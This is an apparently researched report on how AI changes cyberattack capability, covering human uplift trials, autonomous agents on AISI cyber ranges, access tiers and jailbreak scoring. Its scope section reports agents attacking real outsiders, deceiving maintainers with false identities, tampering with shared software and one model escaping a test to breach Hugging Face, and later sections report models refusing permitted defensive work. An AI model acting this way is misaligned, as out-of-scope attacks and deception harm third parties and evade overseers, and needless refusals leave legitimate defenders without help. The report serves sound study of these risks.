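The most relevant interpretation is that AI's advantage shrinks as skill rises. The solve-rate ratio falls from 3.2 across all teams to 2.84 for the top quarter, 2.3 for the top tenth and 1.69 for the top 5%. Hack The Box describes these groups as early-career, mid-career and elite. But it sorted teams by their rank in the contest, the result it wanted to explain, so a beginner whose agent solved 30 puzzles would count as elite. Groups chosen for their high scores will also have similar scores, so the ratio would probably have fallen towards the top however much AI helped. The best human-only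 team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, which at least shows that the strongest people did not need AI to win.

Speed shows the opposite pattern. In the top 5%, AI-assisted teams solved puzzles about four times as fast as human-only teams. The briefing reports that AI-assisted teams were also 43% faster across all teams that solved anything, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. The briefing uses median times, which a few very slow teams barely affect, and this may explain the discrepancy. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. All three sources agree that the top AI-assisted teams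 were faster.

### Watching people use an assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) recorded what players did with AI at a 24-hour university CTF. RAND's summary figures and scoreboards don't show this. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study and got an assistant that gave them access to several Claude models. The 17 puzzles were new, so the models could not have learned the solutions from published write-ups.

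Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but during it the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask for a solution. Players typically ran a suggested command and reported its output within 23 seconds, which left little time to think, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The person who wrote the puzzles reviewed some of the logs and thought that players had come to do little more than pass commands and output between the AI and the computer.

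Some of the lowest-scoring teams repeatedly asked the model for a full solution without adding any information. They succeeded 13% of the time, about half the rate for novices in general. Stronger players gave the model more information by describing what they had noticed and what they suspected.

Experience with AI partly made up for inexperience with hacking. Among people who reported little CTF skill but a lot of AI skill, 64% reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those who reported little of either solved one puzzle or none. These groups were small, and Tang and colleagues measured AI skill by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with AI. People who reported a high number therefore also had some practice at security challenges, so the figures probably exaggerate how much AI skill helps on its own.

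Safeguards mostly hindered inexperienced users, whose logs contained 91% of the errors caused by the models' restrictions. One player asked for a person's social security number. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this friction to poor requests rather than to the models' limits. Everyone in this contest had permission to attack, so the beginners whose requests were blocked were legitimate users.

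Everyone in the study had the assistant, so the study can't show how they would have done without it. It does suggest that the person often limited the results more than the assistant did. When Tang and colleagues ran the same models as agents without human direction, the best one would have finished second in the contest.

Some beginners did well. One player with no experience in any of the puzzle categories kept asking the assistant to explain things, used the answers to give it better tasks, and finished second among the complete novices. The player's main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

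### One novice over a year

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one beginner for almost a year. The beginner, one of the two researchers, was a computer science student with about six years' experience running computer systems but none in hacking contests. Using an open-source framework that connects AI models to penetration testing tools, she tried five puzzles from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared her results with a survey of 29 people who had attempted the same competition.

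She solved four of the five puzzles. Her time was close to the survey average on one, faster on two and much slower on another, which took her seven hours against an average of under two. She failed to solve the fifth in ten hours and 20 attempts. Only one of the four survey respondents who tried that puzzle had solved it.

She made more attempts than the average respondent on every puzzle and usually spent less time on each. Schachner and Wachter see educational value in trying many strategies quickly. But someone who was guessing could produce the same numbers, and the 20 failed attempts on the fifth puzzle look more like guessing.

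She said that before the study she found hacking contests intimidating and did not know where to begin. The AI gave her an overview of possible approaches and broke the work into steps, and afterwards she felt able to do beginner-level tasks alone. Her experience sounds very similar to the onboarding effect in RAND's trial. Macaulay and colleagues also describe an assistant keeping a newcomer from giving up on a puzzle.

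One person's results can't establish how much AI helps, as the two researchers acknowledge. Her background also left her with less to learn than most novices, and the study didn't test how she would have done without AI. The survey respondents are a poor comparison group because more than half said they used AI in some way in their own work, though few used agents. The study is best read as a description of how AI might help a beginner with good technical foundations.

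### Does AI help most at the bottom or the top?

RAND's figures and Hack The Box's solve rates weakly suggest that AI helps novices more than experts, but Hack The Box's speed figures suggest that it helps the best teams more. In Tang and colleagues' contest, the highest scores went to people who were good at both hacking and using AI. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things.

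AI can help a novice finish an easy attack, but it can only save time for an expert who could finish it anyway. On a hard task, the novice may gain nothing because the AI makes a mistake that the novice can't recognise, while an expert can correct it. If this is right, AI helps people most with tasks slightly beyond what they could manage alone, and whether novices or experts appear to benefit more depends on how hard the researchers made the tasks. This explanation fits all of these results, but none of the studies tested it.

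How much AI appears to help also depends on whether results are compared in percentage points or as ratios. On Hack The Box's very easy puzzles, 42.6% of AI-assisted teams succeeded, compared with 19.1% of the others. On the easy puzzles, one level up, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. Between the two levels, the gap fell from about 24 points to 14, but the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.4. A reader could cite the gaps to argue that AI matters most for simple work, or the ratios to argue the opposite.

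The tools also differed. RAND's participants typed questions to a chatbot and carried out the steps themselves, while Hack The Box's AI-assisted teams directed agents that could carry out steps for them. Xi and colleagues found in their student contests that agents, with or without human partners, completed more of the puzzles that require repeated testing and the use of tools. An attack chain consists largely of such work, so the difference in tools may explain some of the difference between Hack The Box's large gains and RAND's uncertain ones, though self-selection probably explains some of it too.

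RAND's trial provides the strongest evidence of AI's causal effect because it is the only one of these studies with random assignment. It suggests that 2025 chatbots may have helped novices start, and perhaps finish, simple attacks. The best evidence that AI helps more skilled people is about speed, and it comes from teams that chose their own tools rather than being randomly assigned them. A trial that measured skill beforehand, gave everyone tasks at several levels of difficulty, and randomly assigned both chatbots and agents could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

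### Estimates where there are no measurements

Even a perfect trial would leave out much of what determines the harm from AI-assisted crime, including how many new criminals AI will attract, how often they will attack and how much each victim will lose. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate these factors using expert judgement.

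They modeled nine kinds of attack. Each model estimates damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 12 per gang and the success rate to 6%, the damage rises to $72 million. That is a 44% increase, even though a trial of RAND's size would be far too small to detect a one-point rise in the success rate.

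Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve test problems of a given difficulty. For one of the nine risk models, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. The team also used language models to simulate experts, which gave them estimates for all nine risk models. They then used a computer to draw random values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times and calculate a range for the total risk.

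In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI across the models, so the models don't resolve the disagreement among the studies of people.

These results are a different kind of evidence from RAND's. RAND's trial could have contradicted expectations by showing that people with AI did worse, whereas a risk model only works out the consequences of what its estimators already believe. Drawing thousands of random values shows how uncertain the experts are, but adds no information about real attacks. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, and a trial can't measure those quantities. The language models tended to predict less uplift than the experts and to give narrower ranges, which might reflect better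 judgement or just overconfidence.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree can say which estimate they dispute. Trials could improve some of the model's inputs. For example, if RAND repeated its easiest chain with several hundred novices, the modellers could replace a guess about the chance of success with a measured change, at least for attacks that resemble the test.

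## What changes when an AI agent does the work itself?

The volunteers in RAND's trial had to carry out each step of the attack themselves, but an agent can do that work for them. Agents therefore undermine rules that assume an attacker must first learn to attack. They also create a new problem for testers, because an agent may attack systems that nobody told it to attack.

### RAND's retest

In June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to get around frozen processes. RAND's team concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code, which a chatbot can help with, can now complete attacks that technically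 trained people had failed to complete with a chatbot.

In the retest, the researchers ran the agent themselves and compared it with people who had taken part months earlier. The retest had no novices and no control group, so it was not a second uplift trial. A novice might not notice a frozen process, or might give up at the first refusal. The models were also newer and could now act on their own, and the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

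One model also built on progress that a different model had made on a target, which probably saved time and money compared with starting on a fresh system. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning that an organisation that only partly cleans up after one intrusion may make the next one cheaper.

Even so, the main finding doesn't need a control group, because luck is not a serious explanation when an agent finishes in one hour a task that almost nobody finishes in eight. A randomised trial would measure how many ordinary beginners could get the agent to do this without help, which is a different question.

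### The UK's hardest test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. By May, a newer version had completed both ranges AISI was then using.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to take control of the research network. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help.

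| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

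Some of AISI's caveats make the result less impressive. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of the network's protections, and the software lacked the latest fixes. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so they could skip a stage of the attack. But AISI also notes that a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might have produced faster results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

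Results were more mixed when the security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one generation, but the model still failed 140.

These tests leave the human out on purpose. OpenAI explained in August that a model can reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a high-level goal. A model that could only teach a person to do this would not meet that criterion.

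### What a test without defenders leaves out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. In July AISI had acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. Under those conditions an agent can try a hundred approaches, trigger an alert with each, and lose nothing. At a company with a good security team, an analyst might lock the stolen account after the first alert, and the agent would have to start again or work more slowly to avoid notice. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give such a team plenty of time to respond.

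The result is therefore weak evidence about well-staffed organisations. It may be better evidence about places like the clinic, which probably has nobody reading alerts at night. But the clinic's network would differ from Zero Energy, which had no real users, no cloud login services and none of the old, half-forgotten machines that real organisations accumulate. Cloud login services might have slowed the models down, while old machines and trusting staff might have helped them.

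RAND's retest has the same gap. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests in which defenders can detect an attack and fight back. They accept that such tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Beating a weak team doesn't show that a model can beat a strong one, so testers would need to try it against several teams.

### Teaching and doing

The rules for courses and certificates assume that people have to learn before they can attack. Learning takes years, during which teachers may notice warning signs and students may want to keep their classmates' respect. Most students also hear a lecture on the law or sign a code of conduct. Even a graduate who turns to crime can attack only a limited number of systems in a week.

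Someone who directs an agent can skip all of this, because the agent does the work and the person doesn't have to learn how. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could complete security tasks that call for less than a year of human experience. By 2025 they were starting to complete tasks that usually call for more than ten years.

Labour may matter even more than skill. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has done more than anything else to keep cyberattacks from having large strategic effects, and that agents will mainly relieve that shortage. He is writing about statecraft, but criminal gangs face the same shortage on a smaller scale. The University of Calgary's virus course expected sixteen students, while $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 attacks at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's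 runs on Zero Energy, and those attacks could all run at once.

The argument is weakest on ethics. Nobody has shown that lectures or codes of conduct keep students honest, and the ransomware negotiators who turned to crime had years of professional experience, so losing the influence of ethics training might change little. But an agent removes the limits on time and numbers, which are more reliable because they restrain dishonest people too.

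Someone who relied on an agent may have learned very little, though, so a developer can stop the next attack by closing the account, but only while the developer runs the model. In July AISI reported that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the finding can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

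### How much of this is new?

Long before AI agents existed, criminals could use other people's skill through free toolkits like Metasploit or ransomware rented from gangs like BlackCat. Security professionals call attackers who depend on such tools "script kiddies".

Recent British evidence partly supports the view that agents differ little from earlier tools. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software originally designed for red teams, often with cheap open models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. But it also said AI was making attacks faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent. Gangs are therefore more likely to attack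 targets they might once have overlooked, such as clinics.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that a script kiddie used to need malicious code that a more skilled programmer had already written, even for a known vulnerability, while Claude Code can write and run it on demand. The difference matters most just after a fix comes out, when the flaw is public but nobody has yet published an exploit.

The total amount of harm is harder to judge. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. The NCSC's later report does not necessarily contradict this, because it concerns attacks that use AI, and the number of those would rise even if existing criminals had merely swapped their old tools for agents.

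Defenders can use AI agents too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how agents could help strengthen systems and detect threats, and software makers already use AI to find and fix flaws faster. Tests like RAND's and AISI's measure only the attacker's gain, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers benefit more for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. One likely reason is that a mistake does more harm to the clinic than to its attacker. An attacker whose agent crashes the appointment system loses one target among many, but if the clinic's own agent crashes it, patients miss their appointments. The clinic therefore has good reason to make a person approve each change, which slows its agent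 down even if both sides have the same AI.

### When the agent goes outside the scope

A tester who uses an ordinary scanner chooses which address to scan, so a wrong address is a person's mistake. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so it can attack the hosting company because that looks like the quickest way in, even if the clinic wrote a careful scope and the tester passed it on correctly.

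During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from its own testing, in which it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, most of which were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

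AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. Such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. A testing firm would normally put both instructions in its rules of engagement, even for staff it trusts.

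Faulty prompts also led some agents to conclude that the task had no solution within its limits. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but all of them involved one challenge under unusual conditions, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

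Four incidents with Anthropic's models had a different cause. Anthropic reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An agent needs to check who owns a target, as penetration testers do, and to stop and ask when it finds signs that a system belongs to a stranger, even if it has been told otherwise.

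Developers can try to train agents to stay within scope, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to do so. But more capable models do not automatically stay within scope. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attempts to tamper with software that others rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The agent's operator therefore needs limits that hold even if the model ignores its instructions. AISI writes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It is restricting network access on its cyber ranges, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a solution within the rules. OpenAI monitors complete agent runs, including the model's written reasoning, and requires a model to pass an alignment check before OpenAI staff may use it.

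Governments have begun to publish this as advice. In October, US agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on securing the environments where developers test their models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The NCSC advises any organisation that deploys agents to decide how much autonomy the agent needs, restrict its access, log what it does and have a way to shut it down in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

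A firm that tests the clinic with an agent would then set the scope in both the contract and the network settings, so that the agent can connect only to addresses the clinic owns. Network settings can't enforce every rule, however. A filter can't distinguish an honest email to the receptionist from a deceptive one, so the firm would have to withhold email or have a person approve each message. The firm would also still be responsible to the clinic for whatever the agent did, since an agent can't sign a contract, pay damages or lose a certificate.

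## Should access depend on who asks or on what is asked?

A firm that uses an agent to test the clinic can limit where the agent connects. Before that, the agent's developer has to decide whether to let the firm use it for attacks at all. The developer can base this decision on who the user is, what they request, or how much the answer would add to what they could already do. Anthropic and OpenAI combine these criteria because each has gaps that the others partly fill.

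### The case for identity

Suppose the clinic's tester and a thief send a model the same request for an exploit against the clinic's website. Only the tester has the clinic's permission, which makes the tester's attack lawful. Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish the two requests by their text, so the developer needs to know something about the person asking.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted, as well as on the model. OpenAI wants objective criteria and increasingly automated checks because it considers it inappropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

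A claim of permission typed into the conversation is no substitute for verifying who is asking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending networks in a US college contest. Every student had permission, but the models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned it and 11.6% of those that didn't. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, and students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for riskier things. Removing the claims from refused requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, if the researchers retried only the refused requests, the rate could only fall, and some of those requests might have been accepted on a second try even with the claim left in.

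A thief can make the same claim, so developers are right to give it little weight. An admission of malice is more informative because hardly anyone has a reason to fake one.

### Where identity checks fall short

An identity check shows who someone is, but not whether they are honest or whether the clinic agreed to a test. OpenAI requires individuals to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This check discourages people who want to stay anonymous and makes others easier to trace. It would not have exposed the ransomware negotiators who turned to crime, and their professional experience would probably have helped them get approved. Applicants can also lie about the work they plan to do.

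Vetting also excludes people who could help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. When Anthropic gave the Project Glasswing partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, independent researchers on bug bounty platforms got none. Anthropic's terms also excluded Chinese and Russian companies, such as Lenovo. People far outside China use Lenovo's computers, and they too may be less safe if Lenovo's engineers have weaker tools.

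Whole countries can have this problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country's defenders may lose access because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision, while its adversaries attack with frontier models.

### Scoring the request

Another approach is to judge the technical work a request involves and ignore what the user says about it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which three leading models refused a request to collect files likely to contain passwords and erase the access records, but complied when the same technical work came with a different introduction.

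Security experts built their framework by writing sample requests, rating them on a set of dimensions, and looking for pairs with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different answers. They used these pairs to add or redefine dimensions until they had five.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example with a low rating | Example with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Checking code for syntax errors | Finding flaws, writing exploits and using them on outside targets |
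| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Tightening access permissions | Tampering with a hospital's emergency power |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer demonstrates | Running an antivirus scan | Developing new attack techniques |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Converting image files | Setting up protection across an organisation |
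| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Remotely encrypting a computer's system files | Running an antivirus scan |

Linder and colleagues estimate an answer's value to an attacker from how much it raises the chance of a successful attack and how much harm that attack would do. An answer raises the chance more when it covers more of the attacker's task (contribution) and when that task is harder (complexity). When an answer could support several kinds of attack, a developer can average the estimates or use the worst one.

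They estimate value to defenders from how much the help improves their work and how often it is requested, so a small improvement that many people request can matter more than a large one that few need. Complexity counts here too, because an expert answer lets less skilled defenders do work they could not do alone.

One comparison covers two requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a specialised network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as lower risk, simpler and more common among honest users, so a developer could allow it and refuse the other.

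The framework lets each developer decide how cautious to be. The strictest of three sample policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. This policy blocks a request to review an internet domain's security settings because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The other two policies allow the request. Linder and colleagues say the strictest policy would block many legitimate requests, and this case shows why a developer should consider both the risk and how much the answer would contribute to an attack.

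The ratings rely on expert judgement. The experts mostly agreed about contribution, but their ratings of frequency were highly subjective because they had worked in different organisations. Linder and colleagues leave automatic rating to future work, so their examples do not show how the framework would perform on live requests. Because the clinic's tester and the thief sent the same words, their requests would get the same ratings and the same answer.

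### Harmful work in harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also divide a job into requests that each look harmless. Each answer scores low on contribution, but together the answers may supply most of an attack. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a case Anthropic reported in 2025, as an example of the harm that can follow when safeguards check each request separately. They conclude that their framework is necessary but not sufficient.

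If a developer rated every request by the worst attack it might support, it would refuse a lot of ordinary programming. Reviewing requests together is more promising, whether across a whole conversation or across everything an account has asked for over several weeks. The developer then has to know which requests come from the same person, so checking content over time also depends on identity. Developers can link requests to a person more reliably when accounts are verified.

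### What the answer adds

Free tools may already give an attacker the help sought in a dangerous-looking request. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates *jailbreaks* (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

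Raters score a jailbreak on four factors:

- *Capability gain* is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is the range of tasks and targets it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0.

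Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw that month, and no other tool could have done so, it would be rated above CJS-0 because the attacker would have gained something new. A jailbreak that gets essentially the same output today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

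The scale rates safeguard failures, but developers can use the same comparison to decide what to allow, as Anthropic does for vulnerability searches by Claude Fable 5.

A model can still help a beginner who cannot get a free tool to work, but Anthropic's scale gives more weight to helping experts. This makes sense for the most destructive attacks, though a beginner could do a lot of damage to a clinic. If each developer allows whatever its rivals allow, a series of releases can also add up to a lot of help for attackers, even if no single release seems to add much.

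### When verification changes the answer

A simple calculation with invented numbers can combine the three criteria. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a type of security work. Ten of them are malicious, and each of the ten attempts one attack. Verification would admit 600 of the 990 defenders and one of the ten malicious users.

The net value of access is the total benefit to defenders minus the expected extra losses from attacks. Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers request a new exploit. Each defender gains $400, and the model raises each attacker's chance of success by five percentage points in an attack that would cost the victim $1 million. Open access produces benefits of 990 × $400 = $396,000 and expected losses of 10 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. The net value is −$104,000, compared with zero for refusing everyone.

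| Help with | Benefit per defender | Added chance of success | Loss per attack | Net value, open to everyone | Net value, verified users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding common flaws in code | $100 | 0.1 points | $500,000 | +$94,000 | +$59,500 |
| Writing a new exploit | $400 | 5 points | $1 million | −$104,000 | +$190,000 |
| Writing the same exploit once a version is public | $200 | 0.5 points | $1 million | +$148,000 | +$115,000 |
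| Attacking a power grid's controls | $2,000 | 5 points | $1 billion | −$498 million | −$48.8 million |

For the new exploit, verification changes the best policy from refusing everyone to helping approved users. For common flaws, verification is worse than open access because turning away 390 defenders forfeits $39,000 in benefits to prevent $4,500 in expected losses. Once the new exploit is public, the model gives attackers and defenders less additional help, and open access becomes the best policy.

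On these figures, helping even verified users with attacks on the power grid does more harm than good. To break even, the checks would have to admit more than 25,000 defenders for every malicious user. But the $2,000 estimate of each defender's benefit may be far too low, since a defender who finds one serious flaw in a grid could prevent a billion-dollar loss. This may be why Anthropic offers such access to small teams that it reviews in depth.

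The result also depends on how well the checks work. If verification admitted five malicious users instead of one, the expected loss from new exploits would be $250,000, which is more than the $240,000 benefit. The malicious share may rise with the model's ability, because a more capable model gives criminals more reason to pass the checks or steal an approved account. The calculation also uses an average loss, but Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm.

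### Giving defenders a head start

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that developers should actively help defenders as well as restrict attackers. It calls this *differential access*, which means shaping access to advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. Determined attackers can use open models, steal better ones or build their own. A developer that refuses everyone may therefore leave defenders facing attacks made with tools they cannot use.

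The proposal recommends promoting low-risk capabilities widely, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous by default. Even in the strictest case, a few defenders would get access. Developers would choose among defenders by how important they are to others' security and how safely they can use the model. The paper sketches four schemes:

- Many start-ups and security companies get early access and incentives to build protection for critical infrastructure.
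- A large number of security researchers get monitored help with dual-use work such as writing exploits.
- A small group of trusted defenders works with developers to reduce vulnerabilities and improve detection.
- A government or other operator keeps the most capable system to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences.

Project Glasswing resembles the scheme for a small trusted group. Mosk compares its large US technology firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access, and finds that the Glasswing firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

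The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the programme. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose the firms, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

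Developers also disagree about how many defenders to include. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals, while about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that closed access narrows the benefit to defence and makes it depend on one company's private choices, and favours verified access with monitoring. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* holds that a general release needs safeguards no developer is known to have. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach by limiting new applications for its most permissive tier to organisations.

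A developer can also give defenders a model's findings without giving them access to a model they could direct at a stranger's system. Anthropic (2026) launched a service in October that regularly scans open-source projects for free with its strongest models. The volunteers who maintain these projects still need time to check the findings and fix the flaws.

### How tiered programmes combine the criteria

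*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as a system's capability and potential for harm increase. People could use basic learning tools anonymously, registered users could use more capable systems, and vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, with full logging. The proposal covers AI in general, but Anthropic and OpenAI follow a similar pattern for cyber work.

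Access under Anthropic's tiers depends on both who asks and what is asked, since approval unlocks only certain kinds of work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI added stricter identity checks for GPT-6 Cyber, along with monitoring and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when users request high-risk actions. OpenAI also encourages customers to use an automatic review that can block an agent's riskier actions before they run.

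Linder and colleagues suggest writing a different refusal policy for each level of verification. Developers could also give partial answers, or let a model advise on an action but not carry it out. At the clinic, anyone might get an explanation of the letter flaw and its repair, a verified defender might also get help confirming the flaw, and an approved testing team might get a working exploit.

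Developers might eventually build the tiers into the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that isolates dual-use knowledge, including cybersecurity, so that a developer can offer different versions to different users. A version without the knowledge should be harder to misuse than one trained to refuse. The researchers tested models with up to five billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

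For now, tiered access depends heavily on records of what users do, and some users object. Johnson reports an angry reaction when OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. OpenAI then clarified that members could still opt out of training and it would use the data to prevent misuse.

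## What do the restrictions cost defenders, and whom do they stop?

Security professionals complained in 2026 that AI models were blocking legitimate defensive work, and some switched to open-weight models. Attackers can switch too, so the restrictions probably stop mainly people with little skill or patience. AI developers have not published how many honest and malicious users they turn away.

### What blocked defenders reported

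In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the responders wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They had to include the attacker's commands and exploits in their requests, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked them. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that Claude Opus and Fable largely refused the requests. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that they said would usually take days. Because they ran the model on their own computers, they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the records to another company.

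The attacker did not have this problem. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, it was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had removed its guardrails. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, though it said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it stands to benefit from this advice, but its own experience supports it.

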